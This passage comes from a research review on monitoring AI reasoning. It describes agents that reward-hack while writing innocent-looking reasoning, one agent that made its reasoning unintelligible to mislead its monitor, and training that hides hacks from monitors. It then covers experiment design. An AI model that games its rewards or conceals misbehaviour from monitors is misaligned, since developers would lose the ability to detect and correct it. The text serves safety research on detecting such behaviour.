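Reasoning can predict an output well without revealing the property the monitor is looking for, as in the earlier example of an agent that mentions its sorting algorithm but not the security hole. Anwar and colleagues prove that monitorability can't get worse if training only ever adds information about the output to the reasoning, but training isn't guaranteed to work that way.

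An agent could also earn the reward by copying its output into its reasoning. In Lean4, 53% of the chains of thought contained the complete output, but none did when the agent was rewarded for real success. Much of this copying seems to have been drafting, since the copied statement typically ended about three-quarters of the way through the reasoning and the agent sometimes revised it. Removing the copied text changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points in any environment.

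The researchers then tested a more capable model, GPT-OSS-120B, and told it in the prompt that predictable answers would be rewarded. The share of its chains of thought that stated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. Only about 1% showed an explicit attempt to exploit the reward, and the estimated mutual information barely rose. Repeating an answer adds little reward when the other attempts reach the same answer, because the reasoning in those attempts predicts it too.

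A more serious weakness is that the agent's own probabilities determine the reward, so reasoning that only the agent can interpret would earn as much as reasoning that everyone can follow. This happened in one run of the experiment mentioned earlier, in which an agent was rewarded for solving equations and for misleading its monitor. The agent's text became unintelligible to the monitor and had by far the highest mutual information of any run, although the agent became much worse at solving the equations. In three of the other four runs with that small model, the agent misled the monitor to some extent, and in the fourth it stopped trying. Using the monitor's probabilities instead might remove the incentive for reasoning that only the agent understands, but Anwar and colleagues have not tested this and expect it to make training harder.

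The reward also needs tuning. In MBPP, the DeepSeek model required a much larger multiplier than the Qwen models. One small Qwen model produced degenerate text instead of working code when the reward was too strong. A developer training a large model would have to find suitable settings without true labels to check them against.

### Training signal or untouched measure

A developer with a working monitor can train the agent on the monitor's verdicts, or keep them out of training and use them only to find out what the agent is doing.

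The argument for training against a monitor is that leaving it out does not close loopholes in the task reward. Agents trained on task reward alone hacked in 85% to 99% of runs. A good monitor can sometimes change this. In one BigMath experiment, Anwar and colleagues used a Llama model as the monitor and described the loophole in its instructions. In two of three training runs, the agent rarely hacked and solved about as many problems as an agent rewarded for correct answers. In the third, it hacked in nearly every run and the monitor's accuracy collapsed. A developer without true labels would have had trouble telling the third run from the other two, because the monitor was giving all three agents clean verdicts.

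A detector that reads a model's activations may be harder to mislead than one that reads its text. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the start-up Goodfire used such detectors, called probes, in training in November 2026. In one test, models were given maths puzzles and told not to open a file of answers. After ordinary training, they opened it almost every time. Goodfire reports that adding the probe's signal to the reward sharply reduced cheating. The models were about 1/300 the size of the leading ones, and the method works only for concepts that researchers can already recognise in the activations.

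Training against a monitor can destroy its value as a measure, which is the argument for keeping it out of training. Suppose a developer training an agent on BigMath sees only how often the monitor flags a run. When the agent is trained on task reward alone, the monitor flags about a third of runs, enough to prompt an investigation that might uncover the faulty grader. When the agent is also trained against the monitor, the monitor flags fewer than one run in ten. The developer would conclude that the problem had mostly gone away, even though the agent was hacking in 97% of runs.

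Developers have seen a milder version of this outside such constructed tests. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety card for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run whose reward process had access to the model's reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% during training, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, hacks were mentioned about as often as before. This comparison makes the result persuasive, though it is only one pair of runs.

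According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a model can reason openly because it isn't punished for doing so. Training against a monitor introduces that punishment. Losing that openness would be a serious problem for OpenAI, which treats monitorability as a core part of its safety cases.

Keeping a model's reasoning out of its reward is difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for failing to do so, though it notes that Anthropic's risk report relies little on chain-of-thought monitoring. It credits OpenAI with seemingly avoiding the mistake, but OpenAI turned out to have made it too. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in the affected models but could not rule out effects that are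 harder to measure. It kept its policy of not grading reasoning.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* agrees that the evidence rules out a huge effect. It argues that serious damage is still possible, because seeing the reasoning might change the grader's scores by an amount too small for OpenAI's methods to detect but large enough to change what the model learns to write. Small differences in reward can have this effect because training applies them repeatedly.

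A compromise is to train against one monitor and keep another for measurement. The second monitor can catch tricks that fool only the first. This helps less if both read the same text, since a convincing but false account of honest work may mislead any reader who can't see the output. A better second measure would use evidence that plays no part in the reward, such as the hidden test in MBPP. With such a test, a developer can at least see the damage done by training against the monitor. If the agent's reasoning is the only evidence of what it is doing, training on the monitor's verdict could make that evidence unreliable and leave the developer unable to tell whether the training worked.

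<!-- Editor: "Monitorability Is Trainable" is left out here. Its LessWrong page was refused, and the plan says a refused page is not to be sought at another address, so the arXiv copy was not used. The section on what the agent knows already mentions the paper; check that passage too. -->

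## Can reasoning stop being informative when no monitor is used in training?

Keeping the monitor out of training removes the direct reward for fooling it, but the agent's reasoning may still fail to reveal misbehaviour. In two of the three environments built by Anwar and colleagues, agents trained on the task reward alone wrote what looked like honest attempts and then used the loophole. Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied this problem in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* by training pairs of models that differed only in their reward.

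### One task, two rewards

A reward is *misspecified* if it favours something other than what the task requires. Yan and Hewitt wrote a true reward and a misspecified one for each of three tasks.

| Task | Instruction | True reward favours | Misspecified reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer in at most a given number of words | Staying within the limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Judging | Score two responses fairly, one by a Gemini model and one by a Claude model | An equal split | 0.9 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude |
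| Coding | Write a program that passes all the tests | Passing all 10 tests | Passing at least one test and failing at least one |

The researchers set each model's word limit, between 909 and 1,472 words, so that about 90% of the model's answers before training would fall within it. For the judging task, they chose pairs of responses that people had liked equally, and the prompt named the model family behind each response.

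They trained three open models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. For each task, they trained a *control* model on the true reward and a *misaligned* model on the misspecified one, and repeated this three times. Neither reward graded the content of the reasoning. A run counts as a hack if it scores higher on the misspecified reward than on the true one.

Many other experiments plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model acknowledges using it in its reasoning. A model often mentions the hint, so the monitor can succeed just by matching words in the reasoning to words in the prompt. Yan and Hewitt gave both models in a pair the same test prompts. Both models also started from the same base model, so any consistent difference between them must come from the reward. Their setup is also closer to what a developer would face, because the model learned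 the hack in training and nothing in the test prompt points to it.

The misspecified rewards are still artificial, because they rewarded the opposite of the instruction or a bias unrelated to it. A flawed real-world reward usually matches the developer's aim most of the time.

### Most hacks went unflagged

The main monitor, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, read the instruction, the query and the reasoning, but not the output. It gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the model was pursuing something other than the stated task. The table averages the results over the three models.

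| Task | Hack rate, control | Hack rate, misaligned | Intervention score | Reward-intent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Judging | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Coding | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| All tasks | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the misaligned models' hacks.

Both scores are versions of the g-mean² measure used by Guan and colleagues and range from 0 to 1. The *intervention score* measures how well the monitor detects hacks that the misspecified reward caused. It multiplies an adjusted catch rate by the geometric mean of the two models' shares of innocent runs left unflagged. The adjustment allows for hacks that would have happened anyway, using the same excess fraction as Bürger and colleagues. In coding, for example, gpt-oss-20b hacked in 67% of runs after training on the misspecified reward and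 in 15% after training on the true one. The excess fraction is therefore 78%, and a monitor that flags that share of the hacks gets the maximum adjusted catch rate.

The *reward-intent score* measures how well the monitor can tell which reward a model was trained on. It is the share of the misaligned model's runs that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of the control model's runs that it does not flag. Flagging a run in which the misaligned model does not hack lowers the intervention score but raises the reward-intent score.

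The reasoning may still have been informative to the monitor, even though the average reward-intent score is below the 0.25 expected from random guessing. A monitor that caught 18% of hacks and never raised a false alarm would score 0.18, but its balanced accuracy would be 59%, above the 50% expected from guessing. The monitor gave a verdict instead of a suspicion score, so Yan and Hewitt could not check whether a lower threshold would have caught more hacks.

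Detection also depends on what the monitor can see. Anyone who saw the output of the length task could detect the hack by counting the words. The experiment measures only what the reasoning reveals, so it doesn't show whether a developer could have caught these models by other means.

The word "degrades" in the paper's title can also mislead, because the models rarely hacked before training, so there was no earlier catch rate to fall from. The scores stayed low while the hack rate rose, which suggests that in most cases the reasoning never became informative about the hack. Coding shows the clearest sign of an actual loss. In some training runs, the reasoning of the two OpenAI models shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left the monitor almost nothing to read. In others, the reasoning stayed long and included a draft of the program, which the monitor could check. The scores for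 coding therefore varied widely between repeats of the same training.

### What a stronger monitor could find

Yan and Hewitt gave the same reasoning to an older and weaker monitor, gpt-4.1-mini. Its average scores were 0.04 and 0.05, compared with 0.13 and 0.17 for gpt-5.6-luna. The stronger monitor gained most on the length task, where it more often predicted an overlong answer from a long list of topics. In coding, it was better at finding mistakes in draft programs. In judging, it scored almost as badly as the weaker monitor, because the reasoning rarely mentioned a preference for Gemini. Yan and Hewitt conclude that a more capable monitor helps only if the reasoning contains information that predicts the rewarded behaviour.

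Another of their tests suggests that the reasoning contained more of this information than even the stronger monitor used. They gave the misaligned models' reasoning to the untrained base model and let it write the output. On the length task, the base model exceeded the limit in 85% to 93% of runs. In their reasoning, the misaligned models mostly discussed staying within the limit, but they also planned an answer too long to fit. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, the monitor had an information gap, since it failed to predict the output from the reasoning. A developer might narrow the gap by having the base model write an output from the reasoning and counting the words. Yan and Hewitt did not report how often this would raise a false alarm on a control model's reasoning.

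In the judging task, the base model also reproduced the biased scores in 75% to 93% of runs, but often simply by copying them from the end of the reasoning. The monitor could read those scores too, but it did not know that people had liked both responses equally, so a score of 0.9 for Gemini could have been an honest opinion about that pair. The bias would be much easier to see across many verdicts.

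### Reasoning about the prompt while acting on the reward

Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model mainly reasons about what is in its prompt, while training shapes its output to earn the reward. On the length task, a misaligned model could plan to stay within the word limit and then write three times that many words.

This can happen because training reinforces the reasoning in every attempt that earns an above-average reward. Suppose all eight attempts at a query begin with a plan to stay within the limit, but four of them exceed it. Those four earn the reward, so training reinforces that plan along with the long answer. An attempt that openly planned to break the limit would earn just as much, but training can reinforce such an attempt only if the model produces one.

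The hack also has to be simple enough to carry out without written planning. Wang and colleagues tested this by making a leaked answer harder to use, for example by giving the model 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. The model took longer to learn the hack, but it then did the calculation in its reasoning, where a 72-billion-parameter monitor could catch the hack. The same monitor did badly when the model could copy the answer directly. Favouring Gemini or writing too much is more like copying, since neither requires a calculation.

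### Habit, motivated reasoning or concealment

An agent that conceals a hack leaves it out of its reasoning because a reader might object. The models in this experiment may simply have kept their habit of discussing the prompt, but the text could look the same in both cases.

Several findings favour habit over deliberate hiding as the explanation. No monitor took part in training, so the models gained no extra reward by hiding the hack. On the length task, they openly listed the topics that made their answers too long. Yan and Hewitt also repeated the length training without mentioning a word limit in the prompt, so the models had no instruction to violate and little to hide. The average intervention score barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19, and the reward-intent score fell from 0.32 to 0.23. One model, gpt-oss-120b, became easier to monitor because it listed more of the topics it planned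 to cover.

These findings can't rule out concealment, because the models may have suspected that someone would read their reasoning. Yan and Hewitt did not test whether the models reasoned differently when they had more or less cause to expect a reader, and did not look for signs of the hack in the models' activations.

A third possibility is *motivated reasoning*, in which a model argues towards a conclusion it already favours. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found this in Llama 3 8B, a small model they had trained without any pressure on its reasoning. In one case, they trained it to recommend a smaller immediate payoff over a larger later one, then gave it a set of principles that favoured waiting. As training went on, the model increasingly ignored the principles and argued that its choice satisfied them. Howe and Carroll point out that such reasoning can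 be faithful. An accurate record of the model's thinking can still mislead a monitor if that thinking is biased.

In their experiment, the reasoning sometimes misled a small monitor, which correctly flagged some answers when it saw only the answer but approved them after reading the reasoning. The number of these cases rose during training. A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was misled in at most 2 of about 60 cases. The main version of the test may have encouraged rationalisation, because it asked the model for its preferred answer before asking it to go through the principles. A version without this step usually showed the same trend, but less smoothly.

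In Yan and Hewitt's length task, the models planned a short answer but wrote a long one. They did not argue that a long answer was acceptable, so motivated reasoning describes their behaviour poorly.

### Reward description training

If models talk about what is in their prompts, a developer could try putting the reward there. Yan and Hewitt's method, *reward description training*, does this without requiring the developer to know what is wrong with the reward:

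1. Train a model on the reward as usual. Every 10 steps, save its outputs and rewards for 50 queries kept out of training.
2. Pick the five queries with the most varied rewards, and show another model the outputs and their rewards. That model proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
3. Add each description to the base model's prompt, and keep the one that raises its reward the most.
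4. Start training again from the base model. Include the description in the prompt for half of the attempts at each query, but remove it when updating the model.

Removing the description teaches the model to write the same kind of reasoning in response to an ordinary prompt. The researchers include the description in only half of the attempts because nearly every attempt that includes it mentions the reward, and training also needs attempts that don't mention the reward for comparison.

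One description of the judging reward was that it favoured Gemini's response "regardless of response quality". After the second training run, a coding model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to produce a buggy solution. The monitor's average catch rate rose from 18% to 85%.

| Task | Intervention score, before | After | Reward-intent score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
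| Judging | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| All tasks | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.59 |

The average gain is 24 percentage points on the intervention score and 42 on the reward-intent score. The difference is largest in coding, partly because a program that fails every test doesn't count as a hack. If a model outputs a plan to write a buggy program and the program fails all 10 tests, flagging it lowers the intervention score even though the monitor identified the plan correctly.

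The method makes hacking more visible but does little to prevent it. The average hack rate fell only from 0.87 to 0.79, mostly because gpt-oss-120b hacked in 45% of runs on the length task instead of all of them. That was also the only case where monitorability did not improve. The intervention score fell from 0.23 to 0.17, and the reward-intent score stayed at 0.34.

False alarms increased as well. Yan and Hewitt also applied the method to the control models. In the judging task, the true reward was described as favouring a tie regardless of quality, and the monitor judged control models that repeated this description to be unfair. That judgement was reasonable, because people had liked both responses equally in every pair in the dataset, so a model could earn the full true reward by always answering 0.5 and 0.5 without comparing them.

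### What the method assumes

Reward description training needs a first training run in which the model finds the hack, and the hack has to appear in the outputs for five queries. A loophole that works on one problem in a thousand could easily be missing from those outputs. The description also has to fit into one or two sentences, which would be difficult for a reward with many unrelated flaws. The selection step favours hacks that the base model can carry out from a description alone. If a hack takes a skill that the model learns only during training, an accurate description might not raise the base model's reward.

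The description can also be wrong. The true coding reward only checked whether a program passed all 10 tests. According to the description proposed for Nemotron's control model, the reward favoured code resembling the evaluator's preferred solution and might reject valid alternatives. A developer who trusted this description would train a model to talk about a flaw that didn't exist.

When the description is right, the developer may not need the second training run, because they can correct the reward themselves if they read, for instance, that it favours Gemini regardless of quality. The extra training is most useful when the developer can't easily correct the reward, or wants the model to reveal the same tendency on new tasks. Yan and Hewitt tested each model only on the task it had trained on, so they did not show that models would reveal the tendency on new ones.

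Removing the description before each update is important in reward description training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, instead leave a request for the bad behaviour in the training prompts, so that the model learns less of that behaviour for ordinary prompts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models trained with an extra sentence in the prompt hacked in nearly every training run, but almost never once the researchers removed the sentence. If reward description training left the description in place, the model might likewise mention the reward only when the description was there. Inoculation protects only partially against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

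Another approach is to reward disclosure directly. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), a model earns reward when its reasoning cites a planted influence on its answer. The experimenters have to know what the influence is, whereas reward description training is meant to discover it.

### When the reward is correct

A correct reward doesn't guarantee informative reasoning either. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding it only for correct answers. They measured whether cutting the reasoning short changed the model's answer, and whether another model could work out an answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. The first measure fell on 19 kinds of puzzle and the second on 17.

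Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well as one trained to reason first. The models trained to reason had learned from the reward to solve these puzzles, but not to use their written reasoning to do so.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (February 2026) reports more hopeful results. It trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on problems with checkable answers. The models were rewarded for correct answers, with a small extra reward for using the right format. To measure monitorability, the researchers planted a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. They told the monitor what the hint was and asked whether the hint had influenced the model.

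The table shows how much the intervention score rose, averaged over the two models and several test subjects. The early gain is the largest improvement over the starting model in the first 300 steps. The late gain is measured from that early peak.

| Training data | Early gain | Late gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
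| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Choosing the best checkpoint makes the early gains look somewhat larger than choosing a step in advance would, because it also selects lucky measurements. The differences between kinds of data are still informative. Training on instructions that a program can check, such as a required format, helped most early on, and it also helped when added after 600 steps of other training. Science training did not always help. It slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's score on science questions and lowered its score on code much more.

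The difficulty of the training problems also affected the score. The DeepSeek model averaged 0.39 after maths training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. The researchers suggest this is because a model rarely solves hard problems, so it gets too few rewards to settle into a consistent way of reasoning.

### How both results can be true

The two studies use the same basic formula for their main score, but they apply it to different situations.

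| | Yan and Hewitt | *Monitorability as a Free Gift* |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Conflicts with the stated task | Correct answers and format |
| Training data | One narrow task at a time | Four kinds of problem, separately and combined |
| What sways the answer | A preference learned in training | A hint in the test prompt |
| What the monitor knows | The stated task | The task and the exact hint |

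The most obvious difference is the reward. Following the prompt earns a correct reward but may not earn a misspecified one, so a model trained on a misspecified reward becomes misleading if it keeps reasoning about the prompt. The effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the training rewards, as it does for a model's control over its reasoning.

How monitorability is measured may matter just as much. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, scores tended to be higher when the model paid more attention to its prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, and lower when it paid more attention to its reasoning while answering. The researchers warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability", since a model that focuses on its prompt is more likely to mention a hint there. The same focus would not help it mention a preference for Gemini learned from the reward.

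They checked this without relying on hints, by changing the conclusion at the end of a model's reasoning and seeing whether its answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, the results agreed well with the hint-based scores on most tasks, so the gains probably didn't come only from repeating the prompt. The agreement was less consistent for the DeepSeek model. This check shows whether an answer depends on the reasoning, but not whether the reasoning reveals what the model learned to favour.

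Neither study changed the reward while keeping the data and the measure fixed across both kinds of test, so the size of each effect is unknown. A developer who tests only with planted hints could see monitorability improve while training on a flawed reward gives the model a preference that its reasoning never mentions.

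## How can an experiment tell these causes apart?

Many of the comparisons so far changed several things at once. METR's agents differed in training and habits as well as ability. GPT-6 Astra both controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and needs it less. A *factorial* experiment can separate such causes because it tests every combination of the factors it varies.

### Twelve cells from two sets of runs

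Suppose an experimenter gives one agent hidden side tasks, as METR did, and varies three factors:

- **View:** the monitor reads the actions alone, the actions with a summary of the reasoning, or the actions with the raw reasoning.
- **Monitor strength:** the monitor is a weak model or a strong one.
- **Knowledge:** the agent's prompt either doesn't mention a monitor, or explains that a monitor will read its actions and reasoning.

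This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, or *cells*. All cells use the same agent and side tasks, and the experimenter sets every threshold to give a 5% false positive rate.

The twelve cells need only two sets of runs. The monitor reads a transcript after the run ends, so hiding the reasoning can't change what the agent did. The experimenter can make three versions of each transcript and give all three to both monitors. Each run then receives six scores, and differences among those scores can't come from the agent's behaviour.

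The agent's knowledge of the monitor affects the run itself, so the old transcripts can't show how the agent would have behaved if it had known. The experimenter has to collect new runs, including innocent ones. With 300 misbehaving and 300 innocent runs under each condition, the study needs 1,200 runs and 7,200 monitor readings.

The informed agent must get the same description of the monitor in every cell, even where the monitor will see only actions. If the prompt described each view accurately, the agent's knowledge would change along with the view, and each view would need its own runs. Transcripts also can't be reused if the monitor can interrupt the agent, because the monitor's verdicts would then change what happens next.

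To study training as well, the experimenter could add a copy of the agent trained on a different reward, as in the pairs from Yan and Hewitt's study. This would double the number of cells and require two more sets of runs.

### Main effects and interactions

The catch rates in this table are invented to illustrate a case where reading the agent's reasoning helps only when the agent doesn't know about the monitor.

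| View | Weak monitor, unaware agent | Weak monitor, informed agent | Strong monitor, unaware agent | Strong monitor, informed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Actions and summary | 55% | 50% | 75% | 70% |
| Actions and raw reasoning | 60% | 50% | 80% | 70% |

A *main effect* is the average effect of one factor over all settings of the others. The strong monitor catches 20 points more than the weak one. Raw reasoning adds 10 points when the agent is unaware and nothing when it is informed, so its main effect is 5 points.

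That average doesn't describe either agent, because the effect of the view depends on what the agent knows. This dependence is called an *interaction*, and its size is the difference between the two effects, here 10 − 0 = 10 points. A developer who tested only unaware agents would expect raw reasoning to add 10 points against an agent that knows about the monitor, when it actually adds none.

In the invented data, the catch rate from actions alone is the same for both kinds of agent, so the loss in detection must come from the reasoning. If that rate had fallen too, it would suggest that the agent had probably changed its actions as well. If raw reasoning had helped only the strong monitor, the reasoning would have contained evidence that the weak monitor failed to use.

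Xu's experiment with data leaks showed a large interaction of this kind. Adding only a second run raised balanced accuracy by 15.3 points, and adding only the comparison rule lowered it by 0.1 points. If the two effects had added up, both changes together would have given 65.7%. They gave 90.0%, so the interaction was 24.3 points.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the experimenter wants to tell a catch rate of 70% from one of 80%, using separate runs for each. The usual standard is 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of misbehaving runs needed in each group, or *arm*, is then about

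n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. This gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290 runs per arm and 580 in total.

Detecting an interaction of 10 points takes roughly four times as many runs as detecting a 10-point difference between two cells. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so chance errors from four cells add up instead of two. Each cell therefore needs about twice as many runs, and there are twice as many cells. For the strong monitor in the table, with catch rates of 70%, 80%, 70% and 70%, the same formula gives about 620 runs per cell, or 2,480 in total.

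An interaction can also be larger than the main effect. In the invented table, the interaction is 10 points, twice the 5-point main effect of raw reasoning. According to *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials*, a medical trial large enough to detect its overall effect is generally large enough to detect an interaction twice that size.

Reusing transcripts greatly reduces the number the study needs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that comparisons on the same items can be several times more powerful. Suppose raw reasoning lets the strong monitor catch an extra 13% of the unaware agent's bad runs but makes it miss 3% it would otherwise have caught. The net gain is still 10 points, but the experimenter needs only about 120 transcripts, each read twice, to detect it. If raw reasoning also changes the verdict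 on 6% of the informed agent's bad runs, half in each direction, about 165 bad runs under each knowledge condition are enough to detect the interaction.

Measuring the effect of knowledge itself takes more runs, because the two agents produce different runs. That comparison is why the experiment should collect about 300 bad runs under each condition.

Twelve cells also give 66 pairs to compare. If no real differences existed, about three would still look significant at the 5% level. The experimenter should choose a few comparisons in advance or correct for the number made. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies such a correction to every pairwise comparison.

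### Problems with the agent's runs

**Refusals and failed side tasks** make a monitor look better than it is on METR's "percent uncaught" measure. Counting only completed side tasks removes this error, but the catch rate can then change with the mix of tasks the agent completes. Suppose the monitor catches 50% of runs with a subtle side task and 90% of runs with a conspicuous one. An unaware agent completes each 100 times, so the overall catch rate is 70%. An informed agent completes the subtle one 100 times but the conspicuous one only 20 times, so the overall rate drops to 57%, even though the monitor's catch rate for each task is the same. An experiment can avoid this problem by reporting completion rates, comparing catch rates task by task, and giving each side task equal weight.

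**Weakly elicited attackers** make catch rates too high. *Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts or training. METR did little elicitation. An experimenter can improve the attacker on separate practice tasks until further effort stops helping, then run the real test. The experimenter should put the same effort into both knowledge conditions, since a better-prepared informed agent would exaggerate the effect of knowledge. Poor instructions for the monitor make catch rates too low.

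**Comparing summarised with raw reasoning** usually understates the value of reasoning for the agent whose reasoning was summarised. The twelve-cell study avoids this by summarising the same raw transcripts that the monitors read in full. The runs being compared also have to match. For data-retention reasons, METR could collect runs with visible reasoning only on main tasks that were already public, so the set of tasks changed along with the view.

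Reasoning also makes transcripts longer. Most of the transcripts that were too long for METR's monitors came from runs with visible reasoning, and METR scored each as 0. This could create a false interaction, where reasoning seems to help strong monitors more than weak ones only because the transcripts were too long for the weak ones. When METR kept only the runs that every monitor could process, agents with visible reasoning became easier to monitor for all of them. Splitting long transcripts into pieces would avoid discarding the longest runs.

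### Problems with the scoring

**Separate thresholds** keep the intended false positive rate the same in every cell, but each threshold depends partly on which innocent runs happen to be sampled. Only about six innocent runs determined each of METR's thresholds, so the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%. If a threshold is too low, the catch rate looks too high, and vice versa. If METR had treated its thresholds as exact, its widest confidence intervals would have shrunk from about 50 points to about 10. With 1,000 innocent runs, the plausible range for the false positive rate narrows to about 4% to 6.5%. Researchers should also choose the threshold again each time they resample the runs to calculate the confidence interval.

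**Runs clustered by task** make results look more certain than they are, so a chance difference may pass for a real one. Ten attempts at the same side task tend to succeed or fail for the same reasons, and therefore carry less information than ten different tasks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) multiplies the required sample by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between tasks. If the experimenter runs 29 tasks 10 times each and the ICC is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 290 runs give only as much information as about 104 independent runs.

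The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 in the coding study *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which repeated each of 36 tasks 13 times. Adding tasks is therefore usually more useful than adding repeats. Confidence intervals should be computed by resampling whole tasks, as Yeadon and colleagues did with their physics questions. METR resampled individual runs, and its intervals did not account for its choice of side tasks.

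**Unreliable labels** can make a measured catch rate too low or too high. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of bad runs and flags 5% of innocent ones. If a tenth of the runs labelled bad are actually innocent, the measured catch rate falls to 72.5%. But if an AI judge supplies the labels and makes the same mistakes as the monitor, the monitor will look better than it is. An experimenter who plants a side task knows which runs contained it, but still has to judge whether the agent refused or completed it. METR had GPT-5 label the refusals and checked a small sample by hand.

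*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label some of the cases too. The experimenter can then estimate the judge's sensitivity (the share of true cases it recognises) and specificity (the share of other cases it correctly rejects), and correct the measured rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge labels 30% of runs as refusals, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, correcting for its errors gives a true refusal rate of 25%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this correction becomes unstable when people have labelled only a few cases.

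The choice of judge and the wording of its prompt add further uncertainty. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ignoring these choices made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Human-written reference answers also need checking. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a multi-subject benchmark, and judged 16 of the reference answers wrong or unphysical.

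### A benchmark that two AI judges approved

A test can be faulty even if every label is correct. For the first version of the data-leak test, Xu wrote one pair of values by hand for each of the 40 kinds of personal detail, one value for the user and one for the other customer. Two leading language models then checked the test independently. Both approved all 40 pairs, agreeing that the values were plausible and that a single session could not reveal a leak.

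In 28 of the pairs, the two values could be ordered, for example by amount or date. The other customer's value was the larger, later or higher-ranking one in 25 of them. If the order had been random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 27 times in a million. A monitor could therefore beat chance by blocking large values, even if it could not recognise a leak.

Replacing the handwritten pairs with random draws overturned three findings:

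| Finding in the first version | Result after the repair |
|---|---|
| One model stayed at 50% whatever help it received | It reached 79% |
| Letting monitors reason made them worse | The effect reversed |
| Monitors given the user's true value reached 90% | They reached 68.2% |

In the third case, the monitors had partly been relying on the size of the value instead of comparing it with the true one.

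Each pair could look reasonable on its own, because the bias was in the set as a whole. A program that counts across the set can find this kind of bias, and a random draw prevents it. Xu later ran an automatic check on longer sessions and found two pieces of filler text that happened to contain values from the test.

Sabotage tests need similar checks, since an experimenter can't prove that innocent and misbehaving runs differ only in the sabotage. One check is to measure how well a crude rule performs. Several of METR's side tasks end with the agent writing in a particular notes file, so a rule that flags every run with such a file might score well without detecting anything harmful. In the physics experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, a rule that only compared the final answer with the reference had a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, while monitors given the same reference averaged 79.6%. However,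 that rule can't detect a faulty argument that reaches the right answer.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a *null test*, which compares two samples from the same model. In the twelve-cell study, the experimenter could split the unaware agent's runs at random and check that the catch rates of the two halves differ only by chance. A *positive control* adds runs with side tasks so blatant that any working monitor should catch them.

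### A statement of what each claim covers

Two proposals from November 2026 address how to report such results. Li and colleagues want every claim about monitoring a model's reasoning to come with a *licensing statement*. It names the property claimed, the kind of evidence examined (using their access tiers) and each link in the chain from the model's computation to its reasoning, its answer and the monitor's verdict. It also marks each link as supported by a test, unsupported by a test, or assumed.

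A conclusion is *licensed* if tests support every link it needs, *conditionally licensed* if some links are assumed but none is unsupported, and *not licensed* if any link is unsupported. A conditionally licensed conclusion should come with an explanation of how to test its assumptions. A link may be unsupported because a test was inconclusive, so "unsupported" does not mean that the link is absent.

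Li and colleagues apply this to their study of a model that deferred to a professor's supposed opinion, imagining that a university wants to use the model as a tutor:

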